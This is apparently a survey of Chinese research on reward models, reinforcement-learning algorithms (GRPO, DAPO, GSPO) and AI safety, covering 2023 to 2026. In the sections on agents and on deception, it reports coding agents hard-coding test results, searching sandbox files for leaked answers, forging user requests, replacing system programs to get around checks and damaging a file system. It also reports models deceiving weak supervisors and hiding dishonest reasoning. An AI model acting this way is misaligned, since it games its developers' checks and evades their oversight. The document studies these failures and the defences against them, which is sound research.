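- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek's own V3 model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only clear preferences and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. The reward model scores only the final reply, so that it interferes less with the reasoning.
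- The safety model learned from 106,000 answers with a "safe" or "unsafe" label. It reads the reasoning as well as the reply.

Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness or the safety set, and its answers receive only the matching reward. Unlike Safe RLHF, this method does not explicitly trade off helpfulness against safety on the same answer.

DeepSeek used reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

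Those 400 steps seem to have mattered. In the final round, R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. But a language model scores the AlpacaEval answers, so some of the gain may reflect a style that such models score highly.

DeepSeek concedes that there is no reliable rule for rewarding tasks such as writing, and it later worked on a generative reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, for general questions. Verifiable rewards also have weaknesses, since software agents can sometimes pass a test without doing the task.

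### Repairs to GRPO: DAPO and GSPO

Groups that tried to train their own reasoning models found that GRPO was wasteful and sometimes unstable. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua, makes four changes to GRPO.

The most direct fix deals with groups in which every answer receives the same reward. If a model solves a problem 50% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers will be all right or all wrong. At 90%, 43% will be, so training wastes more computing power as the model improves. DAPO keeps sampling questions, discarding those whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes this "dynamic sampling" as a way to address both unstable training and wasted computing power.

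DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit, leaving the lower one unchanged. With an upper limit of 1.2, a word that the model picks 50% of the time can rise to 60% in one update, while a word it picks 1% of the time can rise only to 1.2%. The limit therefore restricts unlikely words most, and the model soon writes nearly the same answer every time. Raising it lets the probability of those words grow faster. DeepSeek had encountered a similar problem and trained R1 with a clip setting of 10 instead of the usual 0.2.

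The other two changes concern length. GRPO first averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. With one answer of 100 tokens and another of 900, each token in the short answer counts nine times as much, so the tokens in long, rambling wrong answers are penalized too lightly. DAPO counts every token equally. It also adds a gradual penalty for answers that are getting too long. Cutting these answers off and marking them wrong would punish reasoning that may have been sound, which *Walk Before You Run!* (2025) describes as a source of noise in the reward.

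*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), from the Qwen team, addresses a problem in training mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts". After an update, the same token may go through different experts and get a very different probability, even though the model as a whole has hardly changed. GRPO's ratio for that token then fluctuates, which can stop training from converging. The Qwen team had previously made the updated model reuse the old choice of experts, but this took extra memory and could limit the model.

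GSPO uses one ratio for the entire answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

answer ratio = (ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ)^(1/n)

In a four-token answer with ratios of 1.5, 0.7, 1.3 and 0.75, all four ratios fall outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. Their geometric mean is 1.006, so GSPO treats the answer as almost unchanged.

GSPO may not work for quite the reason its designers intended. Its ratio weights each answer's influence on the update and also determines which answers get clipped. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weighting but kept the clipping in experiments on a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit probably comes mainly from the clipping. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as a single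 block, and divides answers into segments instead.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Much of the excitement about R1-Zero came from the idea that a model could discover new ways of reasoning by trial and error, as game-playing systems had discovered new moves. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), a group mainly at Tsinghua, challenged that idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025.

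They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model, before reinforcement learning, solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

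Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one math test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

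The choice of algorithm made little difference. For six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy was between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, by contrast, trains a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning, and a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k.

DeepSeek had seen signs of this a year earlier. In the DeepSeekMath paper, Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning improved the majority answer but not pass@k, and suggested that it made correct answers more likely without improving fundamental ability. The R1 paper partly supports this view, stating that the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of reasoning and that the model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

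A model with enough attempts will sometimes be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer to 64% of the problems. To check whether luck explained the base model's results, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning for the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Five of the six clear cases had at least one valid solution. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

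A more serious objection is about scale. Many of the math models had trained only on GSM8K and MATH, and the comparison of algorithms used 2,000 training problems. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, and the researchers left open whether much more training would eventually let a model surpass its base model. They limited their claim to "current" methods and suggested trying longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction. Some of their other evidence is thin; the test of whether the base model would have produced the trained model's reasoning used only two problems.

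Pass@k may also not measure what people mean by ability. On a task with 100 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 37,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish more than a third of the time. Even if training only made good steps more likely, the model can now do a task that it couldn't do in practice before. On this view, the difference between "sharpening" old abilities and adding new ones matters less as tasks get longer.

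Later work has also challenged the result itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite in its title for training that follows a curriculum. As of late 2026, the Tsinghua result is good evidence about the open models tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. It doesn't establish a ceiling for reinforcement learning in general, and it may not hold for the much larger models and training runs that came later.

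### Alignment or capability research?

One can argue that this work isn't alignment research, because a reward for correct math makes a model better at math, whatever its users want to do with it. The R1 paper adds "human preferences" in a later stage, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It also warns that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable if someone gets past the model's safety training. DeepSeek rated R1's safety without external filters as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, so the large gains in reasoning didn't bring a similar gain in safety.

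The other answer is yes, since alignment is about what users intend, and someone who asks a math question wants a correct answer. If Yue and colleagues are right about the models they tested, the base models could already solve the problems but usually didn't. Training that closes this gap looks a lot like alignment. It also faces the same technical problems, since the reward only stands in for what people want and the model learns to exploit the difference. A process reward model that can catch bad reasoning behind a right answer would help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check.

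Most of these papers seem closer to capabilities research than to alignment research. They use math and programming scores to measure success, and GRPO, DAPO and GSPO would work just as well with a reward for something harmful. The research on faulty step labels and reward hacking has the strongest claim to be alignment work, because it examines whether a reward measures the right thing. Counting every GRPO paper as alignment research would greatly inflate China's output in the field, but leaving out all research on reasoning rewards would miss some of its most careful work on how rewards fail.

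## General reward models and how they are tested, 2024 to 2026

No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful or whether a travel plan suits a family with small children. For requests like these, developers still need a reward model and a way to test it. Using a benchmark is much cheaper than training a language model with the reward model and examining the result, which also depends on many other settings. A benchmark consists of answers that people or programs have already judged, and a reward model's score is the share of comparisons in which it ranks the right answer first.

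### Substance and style

The first widely used benchmark for reward models was *RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. By mid-2025 the best open models scored about 95%.

Benchmarks of this kind often pair an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognizing the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan, Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, largely removes that clue. GPT-4o wrote both answers to about four-fifths of the prompts, usually with an error in one of them. The other prompts were harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote a refusal and an uncensored model wrote the harmful answer. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence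 explanation of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. The benchmark compares every correct version with every wrong version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

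| Correct answer | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer looks more polished. An early version of Skywork-Reward had the best average of nearly 40 models. It was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It was right in only 28.4% of the hard math comparisons and 30.7% of the hard code comparisons.

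A high score on the hard comparisons doesn't prove that a model ignores style, though. A model that judged only substance would score about the same on all three kinds of comparison. The chatbot SOLAR scored 69.4% on the hard ones but only 57.5% on the easy ones, so it seems to have the opposite bias, toward short, plain answers.

SOLAR had been trained with DPO. The ratio between the probabilities that a DPO-trained model and its frozen original copy assign to a response can also serve as a reward score. Liu and colleagues compared such scores with those of ordinary reward models trained on the same preference data. The DPO scores were 2 to 5 points more accurate with each of four datasets. Without the frozen copy, they were less accurate than the ordinary models' scores.

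### Choosing among several answers

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark from Fudan, covers a wider range of requests. It contains about 3,200 prompts from real users, sorted into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer should have and used them to score answers from 14 language models. Human annotators agreed with the resulting preferences 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness, so some of a reward model's apparent errors are probably errors in the benchmark.

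RMB tests reward models on ordinary pairs and on a harder task, where the model must score the best answer in a list above every worse one. If a model gets each comparison right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass a list with three worse answers only 51% of the time. Scores on the lists were 17.5% lower on average than on the pairs.

Few models did well on both goals. Among the top ten, models that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank low on harmlessness (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of helpfulness but passed only 51.8% of the harmlessness lists. This may be partly because chatbots with strict safety rules sometimes won't choose between two answers to a harmful request. The conflict between the goals supports Peking University's decision to score harm with a separate model.

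*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute's successor to RewardBench, gives each reward model one right answer and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that hadn't appeared in other tests. One set of questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several right answers. A good reward model should score red and green about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

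RewardBench 2 was still in use in mid-2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests AI judges on it, but drops the questions with several right answers and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop its method. Its results come from the other 1,263, so they aren't directly comparable with scores on the whole benchmark.

### What accuracy predicts about training

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts quite well how good it is at picking the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of their choices. Scores on RMB, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, also correlated positively with the quality of chosen answers, and more strongly than RewardBench scores did. Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether RMB scores predict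 the results of reinforcement learning, because they considered reinforcement learning too slow and unstable.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker. The RM-Bench group compared the benchmark scores of four reward models with the performance of language models trained against them using PPO. Across math, code and safety tasks, performance had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench scores and 0.21 with RewardBench scores. The group calls the RM-Bench relationship strong in its abstract, but with so few models, a correlation of 0.55 or more would appear by chance about 7% of the time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

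Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each time from the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They came from a different line of models than the language model being trained, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

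One reason for the difference is that choosing among 16 answers leaves the language model unchanged, so the reward model judges text much like the benchmark's and its mistakes can do only limited damage. Reinforcement learning keeps moving the language model toward whatever gets a high score, including answers unlike any in the benchmark. Fudan's PPO experiments had already shown this in 2023, when two versions of a reward model with about the same accuracy gave very different results.

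Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that scores every good answer 0.01 points above every bad one would have perfect accuracy, but in PPO the KL penalty could easily outweigh that difference. A benchmark is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models, but not for choosing between two good ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

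### Skywork's preference data

Several of the most successful open reward models came from Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun. For *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the team narrowed 378,000 public preference pairs to about 82,000. Most of the original pairs came from Magpie, a collection of machine-written prompts and answers scored by an existing reward model. The team kept the top 30% of Magpie's math and coding pairs and the top 10% of its other pairs.

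The existing reward model had often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models. The team assumed this was a bias and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores before selecting answers. This worked, but the result depended heavily on the team's judgment about the reward model's errors.

In October 2024, Skywork's larger reward model ranked first on RewardBench. It used the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which had outperformed the alternatives the team tried. Other developers soon adopted Skywork's training data. By mid-2025, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. But an updated version of Skywork's larger model was correct on only 42.1% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

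For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the team collected 40 million pairs and selected 26 million. Human annotators first checked a small set with the help of search engines, programs and language models, but made the final decisions themselves. The team then trained a reward model, looked for the human-checked pairs on which it did badly, and searched the unchecked data for similar ones. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct preference, then

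number of similar pairs = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Each pair the model got wrong led to eight new pairs, while each pair it got right with 90% confidence led to one. Language models labeled the new pairs after being given similar human-checked examples. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs.

The next stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair could keep that label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, also had to agree with the label.

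The 8-billion-parameter version scored 97.0% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, 95.0% on the normal ones and 86.5% on the hard ones. The bias toward polished answers was therefore avoidable in models that output a single number. The model also came first on RewardBench 2, where most of the prompts were new, but by only two points (84.1 against 82.1). Some of its larger lead on older benchmarks may come from training data that resembles them.

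Quantity alone did little. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the initial model. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, while human filtering added 2.3. The team also compared ways of using the annotators:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
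| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Human labels contributed very little when annotators only read two answers and picked one. Most of the gain came when annotators could check facts and run code. This suggests the labels helped more by catching mistakes than by capturing people's tastes.

### Reward models that write judgments

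An ordinary reward model gives only a score, while a generative reward model first writes a judgment, which lets it reason before scoring and lets people read why it preferred an answer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua, introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for the particular request, critiques each answer against them, and gives each one a score from 1 to 10. During training, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its scores identify the better answer.

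Because the model can write different principles each time, it can judge the same answers repeatedly and add up the scores. Suppose someone wants to tell a friend that they can't come to the friend's wedding, and the model compares two draft messages (the numbers are invented):

| Judgment | Main principle | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warmth | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | Honesty | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | Brevity | 6 | 7 |
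| 4 | Clear refusal | 8 | 6 |
| Total | | 29 | 26 |

Two of the four judgments favor each message, so a single judgment could go either way. A has the higher total because the judgments that favor it do so by larger margins. Adding scores also makes the scale finer, since four judgments can give any total from 4 to 40.

A second model, the meta reward model, can rate the judgments and discard poor ones before the vote. If it kept only judgments 2 and 4, A would win by 16 to 11. According to figures in the Skywork-V2 paper, this filter added 1.3 to 2.8 points on four benchmarks. It gave its best results with just eight judgments.

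With 32 judgments and no filter, the 27-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM did about as well on RewardBench as a version with 671 billion parameters. The smaller model mainly saves memory. The larger one uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so 32 judgments by the smaller model probably take over 20 times as much computation as a single judgment by the larger one. That could be acceptable for filtering a dataset once, but it could be a problem for reinforcement learning, which may need scores for millions of answers.

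Written judgments don't always beat a plain score. A Skywork-V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters did better than DeepSeek-GRM with its filter on three of the four benchmarks and was 0.1 points behind on the other. But on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest setting, compared with 80.0% for the main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Writing out the reasoning seems to help most when it is hard to work out which answer is right.

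### Does preference modeling scale?

Language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. In 2025, two Chinese groups studied whether reward models do too.

In *WorldPM* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team and its partners trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from public forums. With more data and larger size, the models got steadily better at detecting answers that look good but contain deliberate flaws. On questions with a definite right answer, mainly the larger models improved. Results on subjective preferences, which came from a limited number of people or AI judges, showed no clear trend.

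The models may still have been learning despite the last result. Subjective ratings partly reward style, so a reward model that becomes less sensitive to style may agree with raters less often even as its judgment improves. People also disagree about matters of taste, and no amount of data from one group will predict another group's preferences. The Skywork team considers its own results with unfiltered data partly consistent with WorldPM's.

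POLAR avoids the need for preference labels in most of its training. Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan described the method in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators Are General Reward Models* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the model that chooses actions, here a language model writing answers. POLAR's reward model learns to tell whether two answers to a prompt came from the same policy. If A₁ and A₂ came from one language model and B from another, a simplified form of the loss is

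loss = −log σ( r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B) )

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, but people don't have to label the data because the researchers already know which model wrote each answer. They can produce as much data as their computers allow. A shorter stage of training on human rankings then teaches the reward model which differences between answers matter to people.

POLAR scores each new answer by its similarity to a reference answer. Reinforcement learning with POLAR raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Unlike ordinary reward models, however, POLAR needs someone to supply a good reference answer for each prompt. It is also unclear how POLAR should score an excellent answer that takes a completely different approach from the reference.

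### Information limits and rubrics

Better data and larger models reduce the number of errors that a language model can exploit, but don't remove them. Some defenses instead restrict what the reward model can respond to. *InfoRM* (2024), from Wuhan University and partners, compresses each answer into a short internal summary S before scoring it. The training objective is roughly

maximize: I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

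Here X is the text, Y is the human preference, and I measures how much information one variable gives about another. The first term keeps information that helps predict the preference, and the second removes the rest. Fudan's earlier method for length bias had to target length, while InfoRM can discard irrelevant features that nobody has identified. But if the human raters preferred longer answers, length helps predict their labels, so the summary may keep it.

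The researchers also noticed that answers which exploited the reward model tended to have summaries far from those of normal answers. Developers can use this as a warning sign during training. A 2025 follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, adds a penalty for moving too far from the normal summaries.

A rubric makes the criteria explicit. For an email turning down a job offer, it might give five points for a clear refusal, two for thanking the employer, two for not criticizing the company and one for staying under 150 words. A language model checks each item, and an email that meets everything except the word limit gets 9/10. Unlike a single overall score, a rubric score gives no credit for impressive formatting unless the rubric includes it. However, good qualities that nobody listed also get no points, and a model trained with the rubric can learn to satisfy the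 wording of an item without fulfilling its purpose.

Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand would be slow, so recent methods automate it. *CDRRM* (2026), for example, generates rubrics from contrasts between answers. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges tended to become less accurate when given more complex criteria for helpfulness. They suggest that the task became harder, or that no universal standard of helpfulness exists.

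### Agents that look for the answer

Software agents can run commands, search files and use the internet, which gives them many more ways to earn a reward without doing the task properly. The Fudan survey by Wang and colleagues describes agents that write the expected test results directly into their code, and others that call a required tool but ignore its output. The survey attributes such behavior partly to rewards that depend only on the final state and don't constrain the steps before it.

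In September 2026, DeepSeek described the system in which it trains and tests its agents (Huang, Tang and colleagues, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*). Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to contain only what the task requires. A single unit of the system handles about 3 million sandboxes a day.

Agents searched the system's files and logs for leftover answers and tried to forge requests from the user. Some tried to replace a basic system program to get around checks. After DeepSeek restricted access to files, one agent tried to reach protected contents by another route and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Agents also looked outside the sandbox for existing solutions, such as by installing newer versions of a software package that already contained the function they were supposed to write.

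Installing a newer package, though often sensible in a real programming job, counts as reward hacking here because the exercise is meant to teach the agent to write the function, and the tests can't detect how it got the code. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking the final output can't reliably establish whether an agent solved a task as intended.

They responded with several kinds of access control. Agents can't read the system's logs or use its internal communication channels, even with administrator rights inside the sandbox. For each task, the system blocks all network services except those on an approved list. The agents that build training environments use separate accounts from those that work in them, and DeepSeek removes leftover data between the two stages. The report doesn't measure how much reward hacking these controls prevented, and it describes them as only a partial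 solution.

Xiaomi tries to change the agent's behavior as well as its environment. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), early versions of the model tended to find published bug fixes and copy them. The developers turned those cases into training examples for use before reinforcement learning. They also audit the agents throughout training and prepare the environments to limit leaks.

A November 2026 experiment suggests why blocking access to answers may not be enough. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models new problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history and then the whole file system. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments where the answers did leak, but the behavior of finished models can't by itself show where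 they learned it.

If Gui is right, controls like DeepSeek's should help most when they are in place from the start of training, before an agent has ever been rewarded for searching for answers. Even then, the reward may not discourage searching. If an agent searches for the answer, fails, and then solves the problem honestly, basic GRPO rewards the search along with the solution. To prevent that, developers would have to detect and penalize the search.

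## What Chinese safety research studies, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, many Chinese groups tested whether chatbots wrote harmful or improper things in Chinese. By 2026 they were also studying deception, misuse of biology and chemistry, and software agents that break rules to finish a task. There was still little research on interpretability and little general work on fairness.

### Chinese-language safety tests

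Most safety tests in early 2023 were in English, but a model that refuses a request in one language may comply in another. Three Chinese benchmarks from that year addressed this problem in different ways.

*CValues* (2023), from Alibaba, tests safety and responsibility separately. To test safety, people wrote prompts meant to provoke bad answers in ten scenarios. To test responsibility, specialists in eight fields, including law and psychology, wrote questions to which a harmless answer could still be a poor one. If someone asks how to support a friend with depression, "I can't discuss that" is safe but unhelpful. Human judges found that most of the Chinese models did well on safety and worse on responsibility.

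The Alibaba team also made an automatic version, in which a model picks the better answer from a preference pair, an easier task than writing a good answer.

*SafetyBench* (2023), from Tsinghua, tests only whether models recognize the right answer, using 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The questions cover offensive language, bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics, and privacy and property. The score is the percentage of correct choices, so nobody has to judge written answers. GPT-4 did best of the 25 models tested, at about 89%.

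*Flames* (2023), from Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan, is a test of 2,251 prompts, most with hidden bad intent, that models answer in their own words. Annotators graded the answers on fairness, safety, morality, legality and data protection. The morality questions draw partly on Chinese values such as harmony. GPT-4 gave harmless answers only about 40% of the time, and Claude, which did best, about 63%. The researchers then trained a small scoring model on the graded answers so that other groups could run the test without hiring annotators.

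The gap between 89% and 40% is due more to differences between the tests than to GPT-4 itself. A multiple-choice question lists the safe option among its answers, while a Flames prompt is written to make the model overlook the danger. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users would get a harmful answer.

### Content rules and the choice of categories

These benchmarks appeared as China was introducing its first rules for chatbots. Measures issued in 2023 require companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the application includes a self-assessment of more than 100 pages covering training data sources and content safety benchmarks. By the end of 2025, 748 services had registered. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a small industry that now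 sells help with the paperwork.

The rules created a steady demand for ways to test Chinese text, but they don't explain everything in the benchmarks. Researchers in any country would probably include privacy, bias and illegal activities.

The influence of content control is easier to see in what SafetyBench leaves out. It has no category for "sensitive topics", although an earlier Tsinghua safety test did. The researchers also made a shorter Chinese set of 2,100 questions without highly sensitive keywords, because some Chinese companies' systems blocked questions containing them before the model could answer.

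Other tests cover politics directly. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions that a key drafter of the official standard helped create. Some test whether a model identifies human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as undermining national unity. Others treat academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism. A Chinese model's score on an academic benchmark is therefore a poor measure of this part of *anquan*, which matters a great deal to a company seeking approval.

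### The turn to frontier safety

In its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI sorted frontier safety papers by subject. Alignment was the most common subject, while interpretability made up a much smaller share than the other main subjects. The table lists some of the report's examples.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what a system tends to do | Making a trained model forget unwanted material (ByteDance, Fudan); testing whether values carry over between languages (Tianjin University) |
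| Robustness | Withstanding attacks and disturbances | Hidden triggers planted in agents (Peking University, WeChat); misleading images (Tsinghua, RealAI) |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and fake media | Limiting misuse of AI in chemistry (Microsoft Research Asia); watermarks for AI text (Fudan, ByteDance) |
| Evaluations | Detecting dangerous abilities and tendencies | SALAD-Bench (Shanghai AI Lab); OpenEval (Tianjin University) |
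| Interpretability | Explaining a model's internal workings | Decoding beliefs from a model's internal activity (Peking University) |

Evaluations changed the most visibly, moving well beyond insults and bad health advice. SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm, malware and attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenEval tests for signs of power-seeking and self-awareness.

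Many of the groups were the same, however. Concordia AI's list of main frontier safety groups included Tsinghua's Conversational AI group, which built SafetyBench; Fudan's language group, which had developed PPO-max; and the Peking University group that had developed Safe RLHF. Established language technology groups had widened their interests, which may be why so much of the work consists of training methods and benchmarks.

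Researchers added new subjects while the testing of chatbot answers continued. Concordia AI's list can't show that frontier safety replaced the older work, because it covers only frontier models. According to the 2024 report, China's industry associations were still concerned mainly with content and data security.

### Strong models and weak supervisors

If AI systems become more capable than their human supervisors, the supervisors will sometimes reward bad answers without realizing they are bad. Researchers can simulate this problem by having a weak model supervise a strong one. OpenAI did so in 2023 and found that the strong model often outperformed its supervisor.

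In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), researchers from Renmin University and Tencent asked whether that encouraging result could hide a failure they called weak-to-strong deception, in which a strong model behaves well on the questions its supervisor understands and badly on the rest.

The researchers trained a strong model on two conflicting goals. A weak model's labels taught it to prefer harmless answers, while another part of the training favored a competing goal, such as helpfulness. They compared it with a model trained without the conflict and looked at the mistakes that appeared only with the conflict. If the conflict just made the model less accurate in general, these mistakes should be spread across all the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. If they were concentrated on questions that the strong model could otherwise answer correctly and the weak one couldn't, the weak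 model would be unlikely to catch them as supervisor.

The researchers found this concentration in every setting, both when training reward models and when using preference optimization methods such as DPO. The concentration grew as the gap in ability between the two models widened. Adding an intermediate model, which learned from the weak model and then supervised the strong one, helped somewhat.

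Part of the growth may result from the gap in knowledge alone. Suppose the strong model can answer 80 questions and the weak model can answer 60 of those. If the strong model makes mistakes at random among the 80, 25% of them will be on questions the weak model can't answer. If the weak model can answer only 20 of the 80, the figure is 75%, with no change in the strong model's behavior.

"Deception" is also a strong word for this pattern, since a model could produce it without any intention to mislead. The models tested were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. But the experiment tests a real weakness of preference training. A reward model trained on a supervisor's labels can look accurate to that supervisor and still fail on the cases where the supervisor needs help.

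### Deception in written reasoning

In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025), Peking University's group studied deception that appears in a model's own reasoning. The group built DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios covering five kinds of deceptive behavior, including flattery and pretending to be aligned. It found that letting models reason at length before answering tended to make the deception worse.

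The group then trained a model to assess its own reasoning as it went along. The assessment flags misaligned strategies and serves as an extra reward for honest reasoning during reinforcement learning. Deceptive behavior fell by an average of 43.8%, with little effect on the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks.

This method also uses reward modeling, so it risks reward hacking. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks honest could learn to hide its dishonest reasoning. The researchers reported fewer disguised thoughts than when an outside weak judge supplied the reward. That is encouraging, but they tested the method largely on their own benchmark, which a model would pass if it hid its intentions well enough.

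### SafeWork-R1 and tests for severe risks

Shanghai AI Lab tried to make safety part of reasoning training from the start. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes an image-and-text model trained from a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. During reinforcement learning, several scoring models, which the lab calls verifiers, score it on safety, values and factual knowledge. The lab intended the model to learn to reason about possible harm before it answers, rather than learn only which final answer people prefer.

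SafeWork-R1 improved on the original Qwen model by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks without losing general ability. The lab says this supports its "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should advance together, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. But the benchmarks mostly concern unsafe requests and images, so a model could do well on them and still be dangerous as an agent with access to a company's computers.

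The lab tests for those dangers separately. In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI published a framework with two kinds of threshold. Crossing a "yellow line" calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, while crossing a "red line" means suspending development or deployment. A companion report applied the thresholds to leading models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception.

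No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were also in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. For most models, the researchers couldn't rule out the yellow zone in biology and chemistry. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

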